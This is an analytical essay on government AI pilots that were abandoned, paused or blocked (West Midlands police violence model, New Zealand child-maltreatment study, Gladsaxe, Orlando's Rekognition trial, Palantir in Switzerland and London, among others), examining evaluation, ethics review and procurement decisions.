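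The police published their results that October in a four-sentence statement. As ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns* points out, they didn't say how long each screening took, how many officers each scanner needed or how many riders refused. This was the most useful information the pilot could have provided because, unlike false alarms, it depends on how a rush-hour crowd behaves and can't be measured in a laboratory.

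Adams had called the programme "very impressive" in late August. The Legal Aid Society, which represents New Yorkers who can't afford a lawyer, called it a "failed pilot", according to City & State New York (2024). Finding twelve knives in a month can support either opinion unless someone has said beforehand how many needless searches are acceptable for each weapon found.

In October, two months after the last scan, a New York police spokesperson said the department was still evaluating the outcome and had no contract with Evolv. The city's Department of Investigation was also looking into the pilot.

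### Two successful prototypes that went no further

By January 2025, the UK's Department for Work and Pensions had dropped two AI prototypes, A-cubed and Aigent. A-cubed summarised rules and policy so that job centre staff could advise jobseekers more quickly. Aigent was meant to speed up decisions on Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, by summarising the evidence for use in decision letters. Before deciding on a rollout, the department had called both successful in its annual report, and The Independent says it held them up in November 2024 as examples of how AI could support staff.

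An organisation can call a proof of concept successful and then drop it without contradicting itself, because a proof of concept tests whether a tool can do a task at all, often with only a few users and examples. Tech Monitor reported problems with scalability, reliability and testing, which a small demonstration can easily miss. A summarisation tool that leaves out an important medical detail in one of every 50 claims might never cause trouble in a demonstration, but it would affect 2,000 people in every 100,000 claims.

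The word "successful" was probably the misleading part, because readers of an annual report would take it to mean that the tools worked and would be rolled out to job centres. *DWP AI* notes that there is very little public information about the department's AI, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the tools made serious mistakes or just cost too much to run. To settle the question for A-cubed, the department could have given staff the same queries with and without the tool and asked policy experts to mark the answers without knowing which ones used it.

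Both prototypes used models from 2024 or earlier. Newer models are much better at summarising long documents, so the prototypes' unreliable summaries are weak evidence of how a new version would perform. Testing would still be hard, because somebody has to read the original documents to know what a summary left out.

The department remains open to using AI. *DWP reverses ban on ChatGPT and other generative AI tools* (Trendall, 2025) reports that the department lifted a ban on staff use of generative AI tools in May 2025, though the Chinese model DeepSeek stayed off limits. That September, it awarded IBM a one-year, £9 million contract that includes further proofs of concept, according to the notice on Contracts Finder (2025). The decision to drop A-cubed and Aigent was a judgement about those two prototypes, and the department may well build something similar again.

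### Albert and its successor

An engineer at DINUM, the French state's digital directorate, wrote the first lines of code for Albert, a generative AI assistant for public servants, in June 2023. The prime minister later said in a published speech that Albert would "revolutionise" public services.

DINUM tried Albert at France services offices, whose advisers help the public with administrative procedures. According to Préfecture de la Vienne's *Intelligence artificielle : 5 France services de la Vienne mobilisées* (2024), the trial involved 26 offices across the country. The five in Vienne volunteered and started on 22 January 2024. Albert was meant to help advisers find the right information faster, which would have been fairly easy to measure by timing similar enquiries with and without it. Volunteers are likely to be more enthusiastic than the average office, so their results might not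 have applied to the rest of the network.

DINUM reported results for a different AI tool when it announced Albert for France services. After two months, 70% of staff felt positive about using the tool and 74% of members of the public were satisfied with the answers they got. These figures are weak evidence of whether the tool helped. Perhaps 74% of people would have been satisfied without it, and a person who gets a fluent but wrong answer about a benefit may be satisfied until their claim fails.

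Response times are a better measure. Cunéo and colleagues report that staff answering people on Services publics +, a government feedback service, cut their average response time from 19 days to three with the help of AI document search. Other changes, such as extra staff, can affect a before-and-after comparison, but a drop that large is hard to explain unless the tool helped.

It isn't clear whether anyone formally decided for or against a national rollout of Albert in these offices. In its report on 2024, DINUM lists "Albert MFS", apparently the France services version, among eight AI products it had developed, but being listed doesn't show that any office uses it. The case is therefore weak evidence of non-deployment, but it shows how little outsiders can learn from a trial when its launch gets far more publicity than its results.

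Cunéo and colleagues describe a wider version of this problem. DINUM has identified more than 140 AI products in central government, with individual ministries running between zero and 74 projects. The inspectors warn of a "graveyard of proof-of-concepts" and recommend developing tools with the staff who will use them. They also want each administration to keep a map of its projects to avoid duplication. Cheap experiments ought to fail fairly often, so a large number of abandoned projects is not necessarily a bad sign. The failures become wasteful when nobody records why they happened and the next ministry tries the same thing.

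DINUM's later general assistant had a larger trial, with 10,000 licences between December 2025 and June 2026. In DITP's *Expérimentation de l’Assistant IA dans la fonction publique* (2026), behavioural scientists at a separate government directorate set out to measure how staff used the assistant, what they thought of it and what effect it had. The evaluators were independent of the developers, but not of the government. According to Boursorama's *l'État généralise le recours à un assistant IA pour les agents* (2026), the government launched the assistant for about a million state employees on 16 June, the same month as the evaluation.

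In April, while the trial was still running, the inspectors had recommended giving all public officials a secure general-purpose assistant. Their main reason, which didn't depend on the trial, was that many officials, up to 40% by one estimate, were already putting data at risk by using AI tools without permission. If that is right, the relevant comparison is with an unapproved assistant, and an approved one could be worth having even if it saved nobody any time.

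### Trials that ended in 2026

A short pilot can be enough to reject a product when the fault is obvious to users and a replacement is available. In early June 2026, the French Treasury, a directorate of the finance ministry, gave about 100 staff access to Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Clubic's *IA chinoise : Bercy stoppe un test après des réponses jugées biaisées* (2026) reports that several complained of slanted answers on China-related subjects. The Treasury stopped the test on 23 June and switched to a model from the French company Mistral the next day.

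A handful of complaints can't show how often Qwen's answers were slanted, or whether the Mistral model has different biases. But the Treasury didn't need to know this precisely, because changing models was easy and unreliable answers about a major economy could have done serious harm. It could have found the problem earlier and with less effort by testing the model on a list of sensitive questions before giving any staff access.

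In pilots whose abandonment became public in July 2026, Quebec tried to automate its billing and the processing of civil servants' insurance forms with a Microsoft tool that officials considered easy to use and promising. According to an internal memo described by CTV News, data were difficult to access, security rules restricted some of the tool's features, and staff didn't know enough to find alternatives. At least one of the processes was not in good enough shape to automate. A test on past records would have missed most of these problems, because somebody would have collected the data for it in advance.

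The same memo, from November 2024, covers a prototype chatbot for the province's open data portal. The chatbot struggled with complex questions, made errors and responded slowly, and officials judged that the available tools were "not yet mature". That was a sensible reason to wait in 2024, but it is much weaker now that models are far better. The ministry cited the arrival of newer technologies as one reason for abandoning the two automation pilots, and the government has since formed partnerships with Mistral and the Canadian company Cohere.

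Stéfanie Vallée, who researches digital transformation at the Université du Québec à Chicoutimi, called the decision to stop "wise" and said that a government can't just digitise chaos. She thought Quebec had not yet worked out how to organise and share its data. A better model would probably fix most of what went wrong with the chatbot, but it would help much less with a billing process where staff can't easily access the data.

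## Who can say no: committees, regulators and ministers

In most of the trials described so far, the organisation that ran the trial also decided what to do next. Some public projects must also be reviewed by somebody outside the team, such as an ethics committee, a data protection authority or a minister. How much of a check this provides depends largely on whether the reviewer is independent, has access to the technical evidence, can make binding decisions and publishes its reasons. Independence matters because people who have spent two years building a model usually want to use it. A reviewer who can't see the technical evidence can judge only the team's description of the system. If the reasons aren't published, outsiders can't tell whether the decision was a good one.

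### A violence prediction model in the West Midlands

The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, funded the National Data Analytics Solution (NDAS), a programme that West Midlands Police led for several forces. One of its models scored people already known to the police to predict who would commit a first serious violent offence with a gun or knife within two years. It used crime reports, custody records, intelligence reports and people's links to known offenders. The West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee Briefing Note* (2019) gives the model's precision on past records as 54% in the West Midlands and 74% in West Yorkshire.

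The force's ethics committee advises the chief constable and the elected police and crime commissioner. It can recommend approving a project, with or without changes, or rejecting it, or it can ask for more information. Superintendent Nick Dale presented the violence model in November 2019. Of the 2.4 million people in the data, about 1,300 (roughly 0.05%) went on to commit a first offence of this kind. The police wanted a list of 100 to 150 people, because a force would struggle to work with more. Dale called this an "unprecedented opportunity to intervene and change people's lives".

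Almost all the members thought a precision of 54% was very low, according to the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *EC Item 6 Minutes and Advice* (2019). They also wanted to know how many of these people the police already considered high risk. They voted unanimously to ask for more information.

The committee was right that a list with nearly half its names wrong could do a lot of harm. But 54% correct is about 1,000 times the base rate, a result so good for predicting rare events in people's lives that it suggested a mistake somewhere. The minutes don't record anyone raising that possibility.

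While preparing the model for live use, the NDAS team found a coding error in its definition of the training data. It concluded that it could not identify people before their first gun or knife offence "with any degree of precision", as it told the committee in the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *National Data Analytics Solution Submission to WMP Ethics Committee, March 2020* (2020). The submission gave no corrected percentage, but performance had dropped enough for the team to call the original aim unviable.

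By then the team was exploring other versions and said the results looked positive. The committee asked the team to consider, alongside any new version, whether police data could support this kind of prediction at all. In July 2020 Dale returned with a version that listed the 100 people at highest risk and could concentrate on those under 25. Officers would need their own justification before acting on a score. Dale said early indications were that this version was more precise than the force's existing way of choosing people.

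One member felt that the project was "being pushed forward no matter what", and several others agreed. The committee voted unanimously to advise rejecting the project. It explained in the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *EC Minutes and Advice* (2020) that it still had too little information on how the model would improve current decisions, why the model's accuracy was sufficient, and what would protect young people from unjust or coercive interventions.

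The police appear to have stopped there. The West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee Briefing Note NDAS VC Prep for June Submission* (2021) lists the model as "paused due to the inclusion of predictive analytics". The police may have accepted the committee's objections, or they may have had their own reasons to avoid prediction. According to the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee Minutes and Advice 09.11.22* (2023), NDAS lost its funding in September 2022, and the team deleted the data but kept the code. The committee had approved a modern slavery tool from the same programme with minor changes, and two forces put it into use. The outcome matched the committee's advice both times, though two cases are weak evidence that the advice caused it.

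The first version ended because of technical evidence from the project team. The committee opposed the second version, mainly because nobody had shown that it was better than what the police already did.

Dale had a reasonable argument for the project. The police already select people for this kind of attention, and the 2019 briefing pointed out that their choices may be biased too. If a model wrongly selects fewer people than the police do, rejecting it leaves more people wrongly selected. Comparing the model's errors with those of the police is the right test, and the committee had been asking for that comparison since November 2019. But Dale offered early indications about the successor to a model whose figures had turned out to be badly wrong. The committee had already asked for more information twice, so rejecting the project seems fair.

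### A study of 60,000 newborns in New Zealand

In New Zealand, a minister stopped a study that officials had designed to test whether a model worked. The Ministry of Social Development had commissioned the University of Auckland to predict which young children would suffer maltreatment. The first model covered children who had contact with the benefit system before they were two. *Vulnerable children*, a summary on a government research site, reports that this group included 83% of children with a confirmed finding of maltreatment by age five. It rates the model's predictive power as "fair, approaching good".

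The ministry followed this with a feasibility study that scored newborns using past records. The Ministry of Social Development's *Predictive Modelling* estimated that, by age ten, about 70% of the 5% of newborns with the highest scores would be the subject of a report of concern, and 40% would have a confirmed finding of maltreatment. In a year with 60,000 births, the top 5% would be 3,000 children, of whom 1,200 would have a confirmed finding and 1,800 would not. The same group would include only 40% of the children with confirmed findings in infancy.

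In November 2014 officials proposed to use the model to score a new group of children and follow them for two years. They wanted to know whether the data would arrive quickly enough to be useful, whether existing services were already finding the same children, and whether the model would be as accurate on new cases as on old ones. They also planned to watch for over-identification of Māori children. No family would gain or lose a service because of a score, although an independent safety board could require intervention in very high-risk cases.

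Anne Tolley, the new minister for social development, told officials to stop all work on the study. She objected mainly to calculating risk scores for children in real time and then doing nothing beyond business as usual. Bukowitz and O'Loughlin (2022), in *Governing by the Algorithm*, a teaching case for public servants, note that the ministry had not intended the proposal the way she took it. The refusal became public in July 2015, along with her words "Not on my watch! These are children not lab rats" (quoted in Vine, *MSD trials Predictive Risk Modelling*).

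The ministry had already applied to a health and disability ethics committee, but withdrew the application before the committee considered it. The committee might well have refused. The Children's Commissioner did not believe that an ethics committee would have approved the study, according to RNZ's *Child abuse risk study 'ethically flawed'* (2015). McLean's *Call to stop child abuse risk modelling study* reports that a damning scientific review by the public health statistician Nevil Pierse accompanied the application. The board of officials overseeing the work also had ethical concerns. An expert group on information security, however, had recommended a trial of the model, provided that the ministry adopted the safeguards in Dare's ethical review, *Predictive Risk Modelling and Child Maltreatment* (2013).

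Tolley's decision was an ethical and political judgement that didn't depend on the model's accuracy. A rollout wasn't close either. An inter-agency working group had advised postponing any live use for newborns, because there weren't enough services to refer families to and nobody knew yet whether those services helped. Tolley therefore stopped an attempt to find out whether the model would be worth using, rather than refusing to use it.

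Some people thought this was a mistake. The New Zealand Initiative's *Overhaul of Child, Youth and Family needs to be evidence-driven*, an opinion piece from a think tank, asked whether the minister would allow anyone to collect evidence about children in the care system, and noted that her refusal had won praise from left and right. Rhema Vaithianathan, the economist who led the model's development, said it was unethical of the ministry not to implement the tool as intended, according to the blog Reimagining Social Work. If a model can find children who will be badly hurt and whom nobody else has noticed, leaving it unused also has victims, but a minister is much less likely to be blamed for them than for an experiment on babies.

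The study resembled the silent trials that hospitals run, in which doctors never see the predictions. Two years is a long time to hold a list of children at high risk, though, which makes Tolley's objection stronger here than in a hospital. Officials could have avoided holding such a list by fixing the model in advance, saving dated copies of the data, and calculating the scores only when the two years were over. That would have answered most of their questions. But it would have prevented the safety board from stepping in, and a critic could say that choosing not to identify the children at high risk is no better than identifying them and not acting. People who think that knowledge creates a duty to act will probably prefer the delayed version, while those who care only about what happens to the children will see little point in it.

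The ministry moved on to a narrower use, helping social workers respond to reports they had already received. It planned to test this on past cases. One group of social workers would see only the case studies, another would also get training and the model's scores, and an expert panel would judge what the best decisions were. The test itself would use only eight cases, which is very few, but the plan included a comparison with unaided staff, which Amsterdam's pilot lacked.

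### Gladsaxe and the missed dentist's appointment

The Danish municipality of Gladsaxe also wanted to find vulnerable children early. Its model added up points for a family's circumstances. The Eticas Foundation, citing earlier research, lists 3,000 points for mental illness, 1,000 for a missed doctor's appointment, 500 for unemployment and 300 for a missed dentist's appointment.

There was a national uproar, and people joked about what would happen to a single parent who forgot a dental appointment. Missed appointments may be more common in struggling families, so weights that look silly aren't necessarily bad predictors. But anyone could understand the points system and imagine their own score. A machine learning model with worse faults might have been ridiculed much less, because hardly anybody could have explained it in a sentence.

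Gladsaxe and its partner municipalities needed an exemption from data protection rules to combine the information they held on families. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, reports that criticism put the model on hold and that the municipalities were not allowed to roll it out. In late 2018 Gladsaxe disclosed that it had continued to work on the algorithm and had added statistical data on children who had already received special support, and on their families. Work stopped in 2019, after the data protection authorities denied permission and the press criticised the project, and Gladsaxe gave no further explanation.

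The legal refusal alone would have been enough to stop the system, since Gladsaxe couldn't lawfully run it without permission. The public debate probably made it easier to refuse, and harder for national politicians to help by changing the rules. The model's accuracy seems to have mattered little. The need for an exemption mattered a good deal, because the municipality had to seek permission before launch. If existing law had allowed the data to be combined, Gladsaxe could have launched the model before most Danes had heard of it.

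The argument for continuing was that early help can prevent serious harm, and AlgorithmWatch calls the project's overall purpose laudable. A municipality that waits for a teacher or doctor to report a problem will reach some children too late. But to find those children earlier, it has to search the records of many families who have given no cause for concern, and a single missed appointment is a poor reason to examine a family. Danish researchers have since worked on a narrower tool for assessing children who have already been referred to social services.

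### When the users decide for themselves

The people who would use a system can also turn it down. Redden and colleagues list the example of New Zealand Police, whose High Tech Crime Group decided not to pursue Clearview's facial recognition. A specialist unit can judge better than most outsiders whether a tool helps its investigations, but it is less well placed to decide whether the police should search a huge collection of people's photographs at all.

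West Midlands Police's data lab rejected one of its own projects for purely technical reasons. It had hoped to predict violence from reports of tension in local communities, but the number of reports stayed fairly stable while violence rose. The lab concluded that it couldn't build a model with any meaningful accuracy, and told the ethics committee so at the July 2020 meeting. The committee had nothing left to advise on and commended the lab for dropping the project. The committee's main effect was to put the decision on the public record. Without a committee to report to, the lab could have dropped the project without anyone outside the force knowing, and another force might have tried the same thing.

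### How the deciding bodies compare

| Who decided | Independence from the project | Technical evidence | Power | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Midlands ethics committee | Mostly independent, though its chair sat on an NDAS governance group | The project team's papers and answers | Advice only | Published in its minutes |
| New Zealand minister | Outside the research team, but in charge of the ministry | Officials' briefing | Could order a stop | Public about eight months later |
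| Danish data protection authorities | Independent | Less important, since the question was a legal one | Could refuse permission | No further explanation from Gladsaxe |
| West Midlands data lab | None | Complete | Could drop its own project | Published in the committee's minutes |

The ethics committee had the least power but gave the fullest explanation. Tolley could end the New Zealand study with an instruction, and the public learned of the instruction only months later. No body in the table combined independence, full access to the evidence and the power to stop a project.

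Review often comes too late to have much influence. When the West Midlands committee considered the violence model in November 2019, the project team described it as "nearly ready for operationalisation". The Home Office had asked for the work and nine organisations had joined as founding partners, but the police's legal review was still to come. Rejecting a model at that point is expensive and embarrassing, so a team has strong reasons to treat every objection as something to fix.

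Earlier review has a different problem, which is that proposals may not contain enough detail to judge. In July 2020 the committee also saw early proposals for predicting knife crime, violence in general and demand from mental health incidents. It asked for more information on all three, and one member complained that the mental health paper had too little detail. Developers had the same trouble with the Dutch impact assessments. The best solution is probably to hold two reviews, one before the team builds anything, to decide whether the idea is worth trying, and another before live use, to check the results.

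The committee also relied on the project team for most of its information. The technical evaluation available in November 2019 came from NDAS's delivery partner. Its reviewer had not worked on the project, but the recommendations were about improving the model, and none concerned the error in the training data. When a member later asked for outside legal advice on the modern slavery tool, the team replied that it knew of no precedent, according to the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee* (2020) papers. Yet the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee Terms of Reference as at 1 April 2019* (2019) lists "seeking independent specialist legal or data protection advice" among the police's responsibilities.

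Even a direct answer from the team could mislead. Another member asked how many cases the modern slavery tool would miss. The team answered that its recall was 60.6% and that the "actual" figure for cases it failed to identify was 17.02%. But a recall of 60.6% means the tool misses 39.4% of true cases. The 17% was probably a share of all test cases, including those unrelated to slavery. A member who remembered only the second figure would have thought the tool missed less than half as many cases as it did.

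The same exchange produced a good remedy. The team offered to describe its results as numbers of people, and the committee recommended that it do so. The team would state that, out of N people in the data, the tool would identify X as involved in modern slavery, Y of them wrongly, and would miss another Z who were involved. A committee can insist on this format without any statistical training. However, this format would not have revealed the coding error in the violence model. Somebody independent would have had to inspect the code or rerun the test to find it.

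Members also had little time. The July 2020 meeting covered eight projects in two and a half hours, or less than 20 minutes each. That year the committee suggested that the police bring it fewer projects and evaluate them properly before starting similar ones. At a later meeting, it ran out of time to examine a model for assessing stalking cases and asked for an extra session, according to the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner (2023).

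Advice is also easy to disregard. A committee member said that in the West Midlands the commissioner and the chief constable commit to responding openly to recommendations. That is better than most advisory arrangements, but the committee could not tell from the 2021 briefing note's explanation of the pause which of its arguments, if any, had persuaded the police. The committee may also have lost some access to senior officers. The deputy chief constable attended in November 2019. By March 2024 the chair was asking whether a senior police representative would come to future meetings, according to the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee Minutes and Advice 27.03.2024* (2024).

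Regulators with binding powers don't always leave a useful explanation. Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, inspected a model that the social insurance agency used to select parents for checks on a benefit for looking after sick children. The agency had introduced the system in 2013 and took the model out of use during the inspection. Computer Weekly reports that IMY closed the case in November 2025 because any risks had ceased. The withdrawal presumably ended the problem for the parents concerned, but another agency planning a similar model would learn little from the closed case about whether its own plans were lawful.

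An advisory committee could have more influence, even without a veto, if the police had to publish a reply to its specific objections before continuing with any project it had advised them to reject. The chief constable would still make the decision and answer for it. Under this rule, West Midlands Police would have had to publish the comparison with their existing decisions or admit that they didn't have one.

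## Purchases called off before or during the contract

Public bodies buy many of their AI systems, and a buyer can stop a purchase without help from an ethics committee or a regulator. The buyer can decline to sign a contract or let one run out, and has four main opportunities to do so.

| Stage | What the buyer can find out | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Market research | Whether anyone sells what it wants | A precise description of the task, and access to suppliers' existing customers |
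| Tender | Which offers meet its requirements | Several bidders, the suppliers' full test results, and the right to choose none of them |
| Proof of concept | Whether the product works with its own data and equipment | Test data of its own that the supplier hasn't seen, and an end date |
| Contract renewal | Whether the product is worth keeping | Records of costs and results, and an exit clause |

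At the tender stage, the buyer needs the underlying counts and the base rate from the supplier's test as well as the headline accuracy figure, so that it can work out what precision to expect on its own cases.

The exit clause should oblige the supplier to return the buyer's data in a form that other products can read. A buyer that hasn't agreed this before signing may be unable to afford to leave. Suppose a system costs £1 million a year, and moving to an equally good rival would cost £600,000 in data conversion and retraining. On a two-year renewal, the supplier could charge almost £300,000 a year more than the rival before switching saved any money.

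### No product to buy

In the summer of 2017, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) asked technology companies about software for its Extreme Vetting Initiative. The software would search social media and the wider web to judge whether visa applicants and visitors might commit crimes or terrorist acts, or would be "positively contributing" members of society. One company asked whether the agency wanted machine learning to make these judgements, and ICE said yes in its *HSI Industry Day Email Q&A* (2017).

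*The National Vetting Enterprise* (Sharma, 2019) describes a simpler system that ICE already had. It used fixed rules to compare visa applicants with government databases and gave each applicant a red or green light, which an officer then reviewed. The new system would have given the same kind of answer, but it would have learned from examples which characteristics to look for and continued to monitor people after they arrived.

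ICE withdrew the request for machine learning in May 2018, saying it could not find an "out of the box" product that provided the monitoring it wanted. A spokeswoman quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, said the agency had changed its plans after gathering information from industry. That August, General Dynamics won a $113 million contract to supply staff instead, including 180 analysts to screen the social media activity of people the government had already picked out.

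Critics had demanded the same outcome for other reasons. Sharma reports that 52 technologists wrote a letter doubting that an algorithm could make such judgements accurately or ethically, and that rights groups and members of Congress also objected. The department did not acknowledge these objections when it withdrew the request.

Independent evidence supports the official explanation, though that explanation could also have been a convenient way to retreat. At an industry day before the technologists wrote their letter, a participant suggested that probably no single company could provide everything ICE wanted, according to *Q&A July 19, 2017* (2017). That February, the department's inspector general had also reported on four earlier attempts to use social media in screening, some of which had struggled even to match accounts to the right people. The criticism may have made ICE more willing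 to accept what suppliers were telling it.

A supplier would have struggled to build the product, because nobody has a reliable record of which past visitors "contributed positively". Terrorism is easier to define but so rare that, even with very accurate software, most of the people flagged would be innocent. Today's language models don't solve either problem, though they are far better at reading social media posts, so a supplier could now offer something that looks much more like what ICE asked for.

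The case only just counts as non-deployment. ICE stopped at the market research stage, so it never had a system to evaluate, and no visitor received a score from one. It also rejected only the available technology, and human analysts continued the vetting.

### Cameras that saw the tops of heads

Orlando tested Rekognition, Amazon's face recognition software, from December 2017 to June 2018 and again from October 2018 to July 2019, but its police never got it to work properly. The police hoped it would find wanted people on live video. They told NPR (2018) that the first trial used eight of the city's video streams and photographs of seven officers who had volunteered.

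Using volunteers was a sensible precaution because it meant the software wasn't searching for members of the public. But a test with seven faces provides little evidence about false matches, which become more common as the list of wanted people grows. If each comparison has the same small chance of a false match, a list of 7,000 people would produce about 1,000 times as many false matches as a list of seven.

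Orlando ended its police pilot of Amazon's facial recognition software after 15 months in which the city could not get the software to work consistently with its cameras (Samsel, 2019, *Orlando Police Department Ends Facial Recognition Pilot Program With Amazon*). Some cameras were mounted so high that they filmed the tops of people's heads. Amazon offered to supply its own cameras, but the city refused. In a memo to the city council, officials said they were "not able to dedicate the resources to the pilot" that they needed to finish setting up and testing the system (Security Today, 2019).

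Privacy campaigners had opposed the project from early on. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Florida wrote to the mayor and council in June 2018, and Detrick (2018), in *The Orlando Police Department Is Ending Its Test of Amazon Facial Recognition*, reported the end of the first trial the next day. But senior officials asked on 6 July to continue, according to records requested by Marshall (2018) in *Orlando facial recognition*, and the second trial began that autumn. The campaign therefore wasn't enough to end the project by itself, but it may have made the city less willing to spend money on it, since a city's lack of resources for a project partly reflects its priorities.

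The second trial ended before the city had completed the testing, so the city learned little about how accurately Rekognition could recognise a clearly visible face. It did learn that using the software would require different cameras and more staff time, which was reason enough not to buy it. A few hours of recorded footage from each camera would have revealed the problem with the camera angles before the trial began. Government Technology reports that an ACLU lawyer congratulated the police for "finally figuring out" that the technology didn't work, but that overstates the result.

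### Hackney's missing data

The London borough of Hackney had a similar problem with its records. From 2015 it tried the Early Help Profiling System, built by Xantura, which was meant to alert social workers to families who might need support. The system combined data on matters such as school exclusions, domestic abuse, youth offending and earlier contact with social services.

The council dropped the system in 2019. In Hackney Citizen's *Town Hall drops pilot programme profiling families without their knowledge*, it said that less data was available than it had expected and that the quality varied, so the alerts weren't useful enough to justify more investment. The council had run the alerts alongside its normal work without acting on them, much like a hospital's silent trial, to check whether social workers already knew about the children the system flagged.

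The system found seven children the council hadn't known about who would benefit from early help. Hackney had paid Xantura £361,400, or about £52,000 for each of them. That could be good value if early help would have kept even a few of them out of care, but very poor value if a teacher or doctor would soon have noticed them anyway. Hackney Citizen's *Hackney Council pays £360k to data firm whose software profiles troubled families* warned that some of the payments might have been for other work, so the cost per child may have been lower.

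The council called the project a "grant funded pilot", but the £91,400 grant covered only about a quarter of the total. A grant can make a weak purchase look cheap at the start, when the buyer should be most careful. Before paying for a full system, Hackney could have asked for a data check that listed each piece of information the model needed, how often it was missing and how long it took to arrive. This might have taken a few weeks, and the council would have learned about its main problem years earlier.

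Southwark and Thurrock councils were trying the same product as Hackney, according to CYP Now's *Early Help Profiling System*. The three councils could have agreed on a common test and pooled their results, giving them many more cases. Commercial secrecy would have made this harder. Hackney at first refused to disclose which datasets the system used, at Xantura's request, though the company later dropped its objection. A buyer can avoid this by including in the contract a right to publish what data a system uses and how well it performs.

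Hackney hadn't told the families that it was using their data in this way, and local Liberal Democrats strongly criticised the council for this. It didn't give privacy as a reason for stopping, and with better data it might well have continued.

### Swiss worries about dependence

One of the Swiss army's main worries about using software from the US company Palantir was becoming too dependent on the supplier, which can make even a product that works well a bad purchase. The software brings together information from separate databases so that users can search and analyse it in one place.

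Fichter, Meyer and colleagues (2025), in *Wie hartnäckig Palantir die Schweiz umwarb*, used 59 freedom of information requests to trace the company's attempts to win Swiss federal customers over seven years. They count at least nine quick rejections, and report that the company got further only with the defence ministry. Some of the approaches ended as follows:

| Swiss body | Contact with Palantir | Reported reason for not buying |
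|---|---|---|
| Public health office | Offer to monitor the Covid-19 vaccination strategy | Chose a competitor, partly because its communications staff objected to Palantir |
| Statistics office | Request for a meeting in 2020 | Never replied, possibly because it was too busy |
| Federal IT office | Three conversations in 2020 and 2021 | No need for the product |
| Money laundering reporting office | Workshop in 2022 | Using the software would probably have been illegal |
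| Defence procurement office | Offer for a military intelligence system, requested in 2020 | The offer failed a mandatory requirement, which the office won't name |
| Army staff | Internal report in December 2024 | Dependence, data security and privacy |

Most of these cases did not involve an evaluation. An office that doesn't answer a sales email hasn't assessed the product, and one that doesn't need the product has no reason to assess it. The two defence cases are different. The procurement office compared an offer with its requirements, but outsiders cannot judge its decision without knowing which requirement Palantir did not meet.

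The army's report, about 20 pages long, called the software's capabilities "impressive" but recommended that the army look for alternatives. It warned that Switzerland could become more reliant on a US supplier and lose control of its data, and that the US government and intelligence agencies might be able to see sensitive information. It also warned that the software could flag people because of statistical associations.

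Palantir says such a leak is technically impossible, and the defence ministry called the report's wording a "precautionary" weighing of risks. A pilot wouldn't have settled this disagreement, because the army could have tested whether data left its network during the trial, but not what a foreign government might demand of Palantir in ten years. Running the software on Swiss computers would reduce the risk of a leak, but the army would still depend on Palantir for updates and repairs.

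Nearly any outside supplier creates some dependence, so the buyer must judge how much it can accept. An army has reason to be stricter than most, because it may need its systems most urgently when it disagrees with the supplier's government. Fichter and colleagues note that the insurer Swiss Re and the drug company Novartis both use Palantir, so companies in the same country evidently reached a different judgement.

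Palantir went to court to make the magazine Republik publish the company's replies to two articles about its dealings in Switzerland. A Zurich court rejected 22 of the 23 requests in 2026, according to the Financial Times' *Palantir loses legal challenge against Swiss investigative magazine*. The judges treated most of the disputed passages as interpretation, opinion or reports of other people's claims, so the ruling does not confirm everything in the articles. But the one reply they ordered concerned the origins of a Palantir product, not the Swiss refusals.

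### A £50 million contract in London

London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) wanted to buy Palantir's software, but the body that controls its larger purchases refused to approve the purchase. The Met had first tried the software for six months on its own workforce data to find misconduct. It then proposed a much larger system to automate intelligence analysis and other work. Local Government Lawyer gives the price as £25.3 million for the first year and £24.8 million for an optional second year.

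On 21 May 2026 the deputy mayor for policing, Kaya Comer-Schwartz, refused to approve the Metropolitan Police's £50m AI deal with Palantir. The Met needs approval from the Mayor's Office for Policing and Crime to spend more than £500,000. According to Hackney Citizen's *City Hall scraps Met Police deal with Palantir* (2026), she said the Met had not submitted its procurement strategy for approval, tested the market reasonably or shown that the contract was good value. She also doubted that the Met could afford it without harming other services. Novara Media's *Sadiq Khan Blocks £50m Palantir AI Deal With Met Police* adds that her office warned that the Met could become locked into Palantir's technology.

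The Met's deputy commissioner replied in an unusually detailed public letter, *Unified Operational Analytics Procurement* (Jukes, 2026). He said the Met had used a government framework, a list of suppliers that have already passed an open competition, and had found only one supplier on it that could meet its requirements. He said the Met had limited the contract to one year plus an optional second to avoid lock-in. He added that a MOPAC representative had attended the 31 March meeting that endorsed this approach, and had not objected to seeking MOPAC's approval in parallel.

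Ten days later, the Met had conditionally approved a contract with the only supplier it had identified. Even if MOPAC had reviewed the procurement strategy promptly, the Met would already have carried out most of it. The earlier pilot may also have narrowed the choice. Jukes wrote that its speed was why the Met had been "ambitious in designing the requirements" for the larger system. Other suppliers will struggle to meet requirements inspired by one company's demonstration, even if the later comparison is fair.

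The Met predicted that the system would save £75.5 million over two years, about £25 million more than the contract would cost. The savings could have fallen a third short before the Met lost money. But these were the Met's own forecasts, and they relied on very large gains, such as one person doing in an hour searches that took ten people eight hours. Time saved reduces spending only if the Met then cuts posts, and it planned to cut about 500. Jukes said that without the system those cuts would have to come from frontline services.

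MOPAC did ask questions specific to AI and data. It requested the pilot's data protection impact assessment, and a member of London's police ethics panel attended one of the meetings. The Met sent a 21-page note covering data security, public trust and other concerns, then answered 49 further questions. Yet the deputy mayor's stated grounds were competition, value, affordability and missing approval, any of which could also have stopped a contract that didn't involve AI.

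Palantir suspected that the company's values were another reason the mayor's office had blocked its UK police contract. A spokesperson for the mayor, Sadiq Khan, had said he would be concerned about spending public money on firms that "act contrary to London's values", and Palantir had been heavily criticised for its work with the Israeli military and US immigration enforcement. Reuters' *Palantir says UK police contract wrongly blocked over perceived 'values'* (2026) reports that the company took legal action, arguing that the mayor's office had wrongly considered its "values and ethics".

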